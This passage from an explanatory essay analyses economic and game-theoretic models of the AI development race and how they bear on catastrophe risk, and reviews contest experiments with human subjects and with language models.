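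The difference between the top and bottom rows comes from how closely the players' dangers are linked. Polborn assumes one threshold for everybody, so if one player is safe at a given level, every player at that level is safe. This assumption would fit AI if systems became uncontrollable at a certain capability regardless of who built them. In *Racing to Ruin*, too, only the most advanced technology sets the risk, but the model has just two firms, so it can't show the effect of adding a third. Treating accidents as separate fits a world in which disasters come from a laboratory's own mistakes, such as a badly run test or a stolen model.

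AI developers use similar methods but make their own mistakes, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two. Polborn's conclusion about numbers is more fragile because it requires a shared threshold, a prize worth less than the loss from a disaster, and newcomers no more reckless than existing developers. Merging ten developers into two would raise the risk from 0.9 to 2.3 percent if that conclusion holds, but lower it from 7.6 to 4.3 percent if only the winner could cause a disaster. Merging them all into one is safest under either assumption, because a developer with no rivals gains nothing by showing less restraint.

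### Shared resources and the cost of performance

In the AGI example, the chance that AGI causes a disaster depends little on whether the eight firms share a fixed pool of resources. If each firm instead brought as many resources as one of the original two, the chance would be about 37 percent rather than 36 percent. But AGI would arrive after about eight months on average, rather than nearly three years. Extra firms that bring their own compute therefore leave much less time to prepare, even though each firm divides its resources in almost the same way.

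The answer also depends on whether performance costs money. In Polborn's main model, players give up only safety to gain performance. In another version, they also pay money for it. A player that values winning much less than its rivals may then stop short of the loosest safety level, and high decisiveness no longer guarantees complete recklessness if performance is expensive enough. Extra rivals also look less dangerous in this version, because the reward for one percent more performance falls as the field grows while its price stays the same.

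The opposite can happen if developers have to buy safety too, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. In the earlier example with independent risks, θ = 0 and compute at 0.01 per unit, adding a third developer lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 72 to 47 percent, even though each developer spends about 40 percent less on performance. Each expects a smaller share of a less certain prize, so it buys less safety, and its own chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 85 to 78 percent.

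## What changes when the race unfolds over time?

Under the share formula, each developer chooses its performance once, and a single random draw then determines the winner. The formula doesn't include when the win happens. In the discovery race, doubling every developer's hazard rate halves the average wait for a breakthrough but leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged. For safety, the date may matter more than the winner, because a later breakthrough leaves more time for safety research.

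A single draw also leaves out what developers do during the race. A developer that has fallen behind may catch up or give up. One that learns how close its rival is may speed up or slow down. A developer can also pause, perhaps because its rival has paused too, and start again later. Models that include these possibilities match the one-shot formula on some points and contradict it on others.

### A contest over arrival dates

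*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI system that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research throughout the period, and more research gets it to the second system sooner. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize under the logistic form, with an earlier arrival counting as a higher level. Gan sets decisiveness, m, at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

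Systems that arrive earlier are more dangerous, because safety knowledge builds up over time. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. Gan measures the danger by cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. One more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by an amount that Gan calls the value of a month.

Suppose that n equal laboratories are racing and one of them considers arriving a month earlier. Three things change for it:

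- It receives its winnings sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r.
- It becomes more likely to win the prize. If the prize makes up a fraction w of everything the laboratories have at stake, this is worth m(n − 1)w/n.
- It adds to the hazard. Its own work accounts for only 1/n of the industry's hazard, so the cost is the value of a month divided by n.

The laboratory stops speeding up when the cost equals the gains. Multiplying through by n gives

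value of a month = r + (n − 1)r + m(n − 1)w

The first term is discounting, the second arises because each laboratory ignores most of the hazard, and the third comes from the contest. With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent and w = 1/2, the terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent, so a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. A rule that set the same research share for every laboratory would require only 0.0025, because someone wins the prize at any speed and the rule takes the whole hazard into account.

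### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

The table shows what happens to three laboratories when one or both of these forces are absent.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only: speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
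| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. If the laboratories first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it adds acts as if every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second.

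The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes, along with the 75 percent risk, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, that the prize is half of what they have at stake, and that compute doubles every six months. Gan then sets the contest's decisiveness, m, to the value that makes the laboratories choose to spend that half. The model therefore shows how decisive the contest would have to be for laboratories to race this fast, but it cannot show that the contest actually makes them do so.

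The results are sensitive to that fitted number. Halving m cuts research to 8 percent of compute and lowers the risk to 49 percent, while doubling it raises research to the 95 percent maximum and the risk to 81 percent. If the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development were below about 12 percent, discounting and shared hazard alone would explain the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates were not for a takeoff at full speed.

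The 69 months also depends on laboratories nearly halting capability research. Under the common rule, they spend less than a thousandth of their compute on it. They accept this partly because in the model they earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose little by waiting. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47 percent risk.

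### From two laboratories to five

With two laboratories, research falls to 11 percent of compute, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, research reaches its 95 percent maximum, the takeoff lasts 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories, so as their number grows, each one contributes a smaller part of the hazard and has less reason to be careful.

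If each laboratory adds its own hazard instead, its incentive to race is strongest when there are three laboratories. Under Gan's formula, that incentive is the same with two laboratories as with five, so laboratories choose the same speed in both cases. Five laboratories still create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard as two, because there are more of them.

### What open publication would do

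If every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all of them work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. The shared-hazard problem also disappears, because each laboratory's research now brings everyone's arrival forward and adds to the common hazard. Each laboratory weighs earlier winnings against that hazard in the same proportion as the industry does, so in Gan's model it chooses the same pace as it would under a common rule.

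This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which equally capable teams abandon safety when they can see that they are level. Those teams know only each other's position, so each can still pull ahead by cutting its own safety. It couldn't do so if every gain reached its rivals immediately.

Real publication would fall short of this. A laboratory that delayed publishing by a few months would keep a head start for that long, and laboratories could withhold their best research entirely. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the laboratories publish. The model includes the effect of research on timing and risk but not its expense, so it ignores the problem that a company has little reason to pay for findings its competitors get free.

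### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. The American president signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal teams to check that monitoring, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

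Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, since every laboratory still gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could make laboratories spend more on safety, but they would respond partly by racing harder. If each laboratory raised its safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

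A company that slowed down alone would not reduce the risk much either. If one of the three adopted the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three. These conclusions follow almost directly from the assumption that the accord does not affect speed. An audit could slow a company down by persuading it to hold back a model, but Gan does not model what auditors find or how companies react.

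### Pacing against a safety threshold

The laboratories in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises steadily at a fraction v of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is below the threshold, but when it is above, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time.

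At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate b, which is smaller than a. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold. If the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − v)(a − b), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Racing makes profits grow faster, and the extra growth is worth the risk even if both race.
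- If λ is above (1 − v)a, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader does better to hold back at the threshold for a while even if its rival never slows down.
- Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

Suppose that a is 40 percent a year, b is 30 percent a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5 and 20 percent a year. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Faster safety research makes restraint easier by lowering the cutoffs. If safety advances at three-quarters of full speed, they fall to 2.5 and 10 percent.

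If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to wait for the other to catch up, and then the two advance together. The leader accepts this only if the threshold is not too far behind. Otherwise the wait would be long and dangerous, and the leader does better to keep racing.

When hazards are not too high, the firms can sustain pacing without an outside enforcer by threatening to race for ever if either departs from it. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. In Gan's model, a promise to slow down fails because the other laboratories can't respond if one laboratory breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful, but it covers only two firms and assumes that they know where the threshold is and that safety improves without their having to pay for it.

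### Hidden capabilities

The threat works only if a firm can see that its rival has sped up. AI companies often have internal models that are stronger than the ones they sell. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of this, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps after the rival finds out.

Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper one it can survive any lag. Between them, pacing can survive a lag only up to some maximum. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year, that maximum is about eight months at a hazard of 6 percent and a little over three years at 10 percent. These maximum lags are long because the example's profits change slowly. If all its rates were ten times higher, the lags would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest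 that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress.

Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop only permanently and that suspect their rival may never stop. In one of their examples, the disaster hazard is 1 a year, if we take the unit of time as a year. We can suppose that each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average, rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If the news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years, each would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Below 0.6 years, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will soon follow.

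Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives another reason for caution about transparency. Early in a race, good monitoring would calm developers by showing that nobody is close to finishing. Near the end, though, a lagging developer could learn from the monitoring that it is about to lose, and respond by deploying an unsafe system.

### Build now or wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race between two states that learn as they go. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and moves up with a fixed probability in each period. In every period it can build the technology or wait. Building the most powerful version it can carries the highest risk of a disaster for both states. A state at level 2 can instead build a level-1 version, which is less likely to win but safer because the state understands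 it better. A state at level 3 can build the technology without risking a disaster.

A laggard at level 1 has no such safer version. Suppose that it is sure to be defeated unless it builds now, and that its loss is 1 from a disaster and η from defeat, where η is the enmity between the states. If it builds, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 30 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of being defeated anyway. Its expected loss is η if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6η if it builds, so it builds when η is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 5 percent, it would build only when η was above 0.67.

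Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance, it builds at once, and the overall risk falls if it catches up because it can then use a safer version. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up and starts to compete. Equal rivals can wait for a safer technology, which gives them a reason to be patient that they lack in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race.

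This also complicates the case for openness. Stafford and colleagues suspect that leaked secrets would make a capable but hostile laggard less desperate, but would make a laggard with no hope of winning capable enough to become dangerous.

Safety research can backfire here as well. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version before level 3 if that version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below 17 percent, both always use it. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes the race more dangerous overall. The change is so abrupt partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. With more versions, it would probably be more gradual.

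*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on how laggards behave. Each round, participants chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a constant chance of ending after each one. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's last move and participants' own early choices all influenced how they played later. A participant's setback did not harm their rival, so the experiment does not show how people behave when their recklessness could ruin both sides.

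### Does the cost of disaster cancel out?

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion than the other models, which is that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy. Let σ be the probability that a deployed system is safe, V its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a disaster to each developer. If the winner takes everything, the developer that deploys first expects σV − (1 − σ)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − σ)D. Leading is better than following if

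σV > I

D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. With σ = 0.8, V = 20, I = 10 and D = 100, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Each would rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as D grows.

The cancellation depends on comparing two deployments at the same moment. In Tan's own model σ rises with time, so a rival that deploys later deploys a safer system. If σ will have risen to σ′ by then, the advantage of leading now over following later is

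σV − I − (σ′ − σ)D

and D is back. Suppose that the remaining risk, 1 − σ, shrinks at 20 percent a year, and ignore discounting. A developer in the example would then rather follow than lead now if it expected its rival to wait at least 21 months. If D were ten times as large, eight weeks would be enough.

Tan could reply that no such wait would last. If a rival plans to deploy in eight weeks, a developer can deploy the day before, when the system is almost as safe. The rival can anticipate this and deploy a day earlier, and so on back to the present. Each step gives up too little safety for D to deter it. This reasoning holds only if the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which is also why safety falls to zero when the best performer always wins.

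Without the cliff, D affects when developers deploy. Suppose arrival dates set each developer's chance of winning through the logistic form with Gan's value of m, so that a day's lead raises the odds by only a quarter of a percent. Two equal developers with the numbers above would each gain from waiting a little longer if D were above about 48, so at D = 100 they would wait. If D were lower, each would gain from deploying sooner.

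*Racing to Ruin* supports this with an example in which two firms divide revenue by the logistic form and each sees at once when the other stops. A year's lead multiplies a firm's odds by 2.7, its own progress raises the prize by 30 percent a year, and the hazard of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent. In every equilibrium, development stops within 3.5 years. Doubling the initial hazard cuts that limit to 1.7 years. A disaster would end all future profit in both cases, so the firms stop sooner because disaster is more likely.

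Another of Tan's arguments does not depend on the cancellation. A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with D. If it estimates its own σ at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, leading is worth an extra 10 when D = 100. Fear of disaster can therefore speed up a race when each developer believes its own system is safer.

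### Which one-shot results survive?

More decisive contests remain more dangerous. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, the latest stopping date falls from 3.5 years to one year if a lead no longer affects how the firms divide revenue. At a tie, each firm can still win the other half of the revenue, so its incentive to continue includes half of the contest's decisiveness, just as the gain from extra performance in the share formula includes the factor 1 − q.

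Shared risk also weakens caution when there is no contest. In Gan's model, laboratories run twice the risk they would under a common rule, even when speed has no effect on who wins.

The one-shot claim that a developer behind its rival has more reason to cut corners still holds if that developer has a real chance of winning. A developer that is far enough behind may do better to wait. Restraint no longer requires a binding agreement if rivals can see each other's progress and respond in time.

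The formula's exact predictions of effort are harder to justify when the race unfolds over time. For given costs and a returns exponent of at most 1, the share formula predicts a single level of investment for each developer. Once developers can respond to each other, the same costs, profits and hazards can lead to either a race at full speed or a safe pace, depending on what each developer expects the other to do.

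## How well does the formula fit real contests?

Models of the AI race usually assume that developers invest the equilibrium amount, that each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and that there is one prize. Any of these assumptions could fail while the others hold. Economists have tested the equilibrium in dozens of laboratory experiments, but they have much less evidence on whether real contests follow the formula. Whether AI has a single prize depends on the industry.

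### Overspending in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, each subject receives some money and decides how much of it to bid for a prize. Everyone pays their bid, win or lose. A computer then draws the winner, giving each subject a chance equal to their share of the total bids. Most experiments repeat this for many rounds. Because the experimenter imposes the formula, the results show how people behave under it but not whether it describes any other contest.

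Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment of this kind in 1989, with pairs of subjects competing for $8. The equilibrium bid was $2, and subjects bid significantly more. Sheremeta (2013) surveyed 30 such studies in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found significant overspending in 28 of them, ranging from 10 to 256 percent above equilibrium. The median was 72 percent. At that rate, two players would spend a combined 86 percent of the prize instead of 50 percent, and four would spend 129 percent instead of 75 percent. In several of the studies, subjects lost money on average.

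One common explanation is that people make mistakes. Someone who bid at random would bid more if they had more money, even though the equilibrium bid would be the same. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium bid is 22.5. Subjects who could bid up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, compared with 30 for random bids. Those who could bid up to 40 bid 21.0 on average, compared with 20 for random bids. Having more money may also make people more willing to spend it. The raffle experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues also suggests that confusion plays a part, because people who bought numbered tickets started with lower bids and moved faster towards the bids that would earn them the most.

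Players who bid the wrong amount in this contest lose little on average. If three rivals bid the equilibrium amount and a fourth player bids twice as much, that player's expected payoff falls by less than 4 percent of the prize. Subjects also see only a win or a loss each round, so they learn very little about whether they bid too much.

People may also enjoy winning. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40 percent of subjects spent money competing for a prize of zero, and they tended to bid more for real prizes too. Some of them may have bid for the zero prize only because the experimenter asked them to. The pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72 percent as much as the prize to explain the median overspending by itself. A related explanation is that subjects want to earn more than their rivals, and one study that Sheremeta cites classified 67 percent of its subjects as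 having this motive.

Another proposal is that people overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. This could explain overspending in large groups, but in a two-person contest it predicts bids of 13 percent of the prize, well below the equilibrium of 25 percent.

### Which predictions hold up?

Overspending matters less if the theory still correctly predicts what makes people spend more or less. In a 2018 survey, Sheremeta reports that most such predictions hold in the laboratory. For example, people put in more effort when the prize is larger and less when competitors are unevenly matched.

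The formula is less reliable at predicting the effect of extra competitors. In an experiment by Lim and others, players spent 30 percent more than the equilibrium amount in groups of two, 61 percent more in groups of four and 230 percent more in groups of nine. Each player therefore spent an average of 30 to 33 percent of the prize whatever the size of the group, while the equilibrium amount falls from 25 percent with two players to about 10 percent with nine. Together, the nine players spent nearly three times the value of the prize. If AI developers behaved like this, adding competitors would raise total spending far more than the formula predicts.

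Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the 2013 survey's data in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*. They estimate that each extra player adds about 21 percentage points to overspending, and that people who play only once overspend by about 45 percentage points more than people who play repeatedly against changing opponents, presumably because they have no chance to learn. A race to build the first very powerful AI system would also happen only once. But these estimates come from 39 averages from experiments in five Western countries, and a company's planners have more time and better advice than a student in a laboratory.

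Companies that keep losing money also tend to disappear, and ordinary experiments leave out this effect. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, replaced participants according to their performance and found that this made the contest less intense. An AI company whose investors will cover its losses for years faces less of this selection pressure.

Most of these experiments also give subjects no reason to care which rival wins if they lose. *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests* (Kovenock, Song and Trevisan, 2026) compared ordinary contests with ones in which a loser's payoff depends on which rival wins, with payoffs set so that equilibrium bids were the same in both. Players overspent in the ordinary contests, but total bids in the others did not differ significantly from the equilibrium. AI developers care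 who beats them, so the 72 percent figure may be a poor guide to how much they overspend.

### Estimating the formula from real contests

Outside the laboratory, nobody sets the winning chances, so researchers estimate them from the results. Sport provides the most data. The baseball writer Bill James predicted a team's share of wins by putting the runs it scored and conceded into the ratio form with an exponent of 2, though later estimates are closer to 1.8. In basketball, with points in place of runs, the exponent is about 14. With these exponents, a team that scores 10 percent more than it concedes wins about 54 percent of its games in baseball and 79 percent in basketball.

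These exponents describe how scores turn into wins. They don't measure what a team gains by spending more on players, and the effect of spending is what matters for AI. Estimating that effect requires data on effort, which is hard to observe. As Jia and colleagues explain, researchers studying wars have used casualties or numbers of soldiers instead, but neither measures morale, intelligence or logistics. Random errors in such measures usually make effort look less important than it is.

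A more serious problem is that competitors choose their effort with their own strength in mind. Suppose the true exponent on spending is 1, and one laboratory spends four times as much as its rival and is also twice as productive. Its odds of winning are 8 to 1. A researcher who could see only the budgets would estimate an exponent of 1.5. If the bigger spender were half as productive as its rival, its odds would be 2 to 1, and the estimated exponent would be 0.5. The estimate is right only if productivity is unrelated to spending, or if the researcher can measure productivity separately.

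In equilibrium, the effect of spending may be impossible to estimate, because two rivals that value the prize equally spend the same amount even if their costs differ. Data from many such contests would show rivals with equal budgets getting different results, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that money has no effect.

Results can also change effort. Jia studied professional basketball, where a team that is far ahead often rests its best players. To reduce this problem, he dropped games in which one side led by at least 20 points after three quarters, and late-season games, in which some teams had little left to play for. Another approach is to find something that affects the result only by changing effort. Researchers studying civil wars have used rainfall this way. For AI, a power cut or an export rule that by chance reduced one laboratory's compute might work, if it did not also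 affect the laboratory's methods or staff.

Even good data may not show which rule is right. A logistic rule and a rule with normally distributed luck give very similar chances, and psychologists who compared them in the 1960s reached opposite conclusions about which fitted better. According to a later survey, telling the two rules apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that many real contests violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the odds between two competitors stay the same when a third leaves. This is a more direct problem for the share formula, because every version with fixed performances has this property.

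The estimation studies that Jia and colleagues discuss come from war, sport and laboratory experiments, and they give no standard exponent for litigation or research races. The exponent is hard to estimate for both. Most lawsuits settle before judgment, so the ones that produce a winner are not typical. Firms in a research race keep their efforts secret, and each race has only one winner.

The race to build advanced AI would be a single observation. If the developer with the highest performance won, the best-fitting exponent would be infinite, because a larger exponent always makes the favourite more likely to win. If an underdog won, the best fit would be zero, or the lowest value the researcher allowed. Estimating the exponent requires many contests in which the stronger side sometimes loses.

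Some economists avoid the problem by assuming the formula. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to work backwards from each competitor's effort to the value it must place on winning. If the calculation implies that competitors who make more effort value the prize less, some assumption in the model is wrong. The test could reveal that competitors are not playing the equilibrium, but it can't confirm that the share formula is right.

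### A simulated AI race with people

Two experiments from 2026 put players in a simplified AI race. In both, the player with more progress at the end wins for certain, and players who tie split the prize. The experiments therefore test how players behave in a race, not the share formula.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Participants raced in pairs, each choosing in every round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, on top of small payments for each round, but risked losing everything. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

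Participants chose the unsafe option 58 percent of the time from the second round on. The rate was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent in both riskier groups. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose the safe option would expect 59 points each, and two who always chose the unsafe option would expect about 7 each. A player who always chose the unsafe option against a rival who always chose the safe one would expect only 12. Many participants therefore took risks that were a poor choice unless they expected their rival to take them too.

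The researchers had planned to test whether people are more careful when the maximum risk is 90 percent than when it is 60 percent, and whether attitudes to risk predict unsafe choices. They found no evidence of either. The results about rivals and race position come from analyses they added afterwards. In the clearest of these results, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen the unsafe option.

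The effect of falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. It appears mainly after rounds in which both players chose safely, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again. Unsafe choices also help players get ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from a player's existing tendency to take risks. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that people who are behind take more risks.

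### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same two-player race. They compared 420 records of play, 60 from each of seven models, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time.

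GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 percent was close to the human average, but people differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted mostly to its opponent's last move, as people did, while GPT-5-nano reacted mostly to the gap between the players.

Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose the unsafe option. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, the pattern reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. GPT-5.4-nano, without that description, chose the unsafe option about 85 percent of the time in every position.

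It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Presenting the same game through a different story changed how often it chose the unsafe option by up to 34 percentage points. The models' choices may therefore reflect the wording of the task more than how an AI system would run a company, and they are no substitute for evidence about people.

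### Does AI have a single prize?

So far, no developer has taken the whole market. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model for most of 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place there a year later. By late 2026, Anthropic's best public model was only three points ahead of OpenAI's on the capability index that Anthropic reports.

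That is a small lead, since successive versions of Claude Sonnet gained about five points each on the same index. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the comparison leaves out any stronger models that the two companies have not released.

By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported revenue running at more than $10 billion a year, and Google was selling access to its own models. This looks more like a divided market than a lottery with one winner. High share prices are weaker evidence of a divided market, because investors would also pay a lot for a reasonable chance at one enormous prize.

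Someone who expects a single prize can reply that the decisive system does not exist yet, and that the record covers only systems that rivals were able to match. A system that did most AI research by itself might let its owner pull away. If such a system made research ten times as fast, and the nearest rival built its own three months later, the leader would by then have made as much progress as it would previously have made in two and a half years. That might be enough to dominate the market, or to gain a military advantage that prevents others from catching up.

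The reply is plausible, but it depends on more than the speed-up. Research might slow down again for lack of chips or experimental results, and rivals might copy the leader's methods or steal its model. A large lead in capability becomes a single prize only if the leader can use it to keep others out. Years of shared revenue can't rule out such a prize, because companies could divide a market for a long time while competing for a later prize that only one can win.

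Even then, a lead of a few months would leave the winner in doubt. If the race is as decisive as Gan assumes in the model of arrival dates, a laboratory three months ahead of its only rival would have a 56 percent chance of winning.
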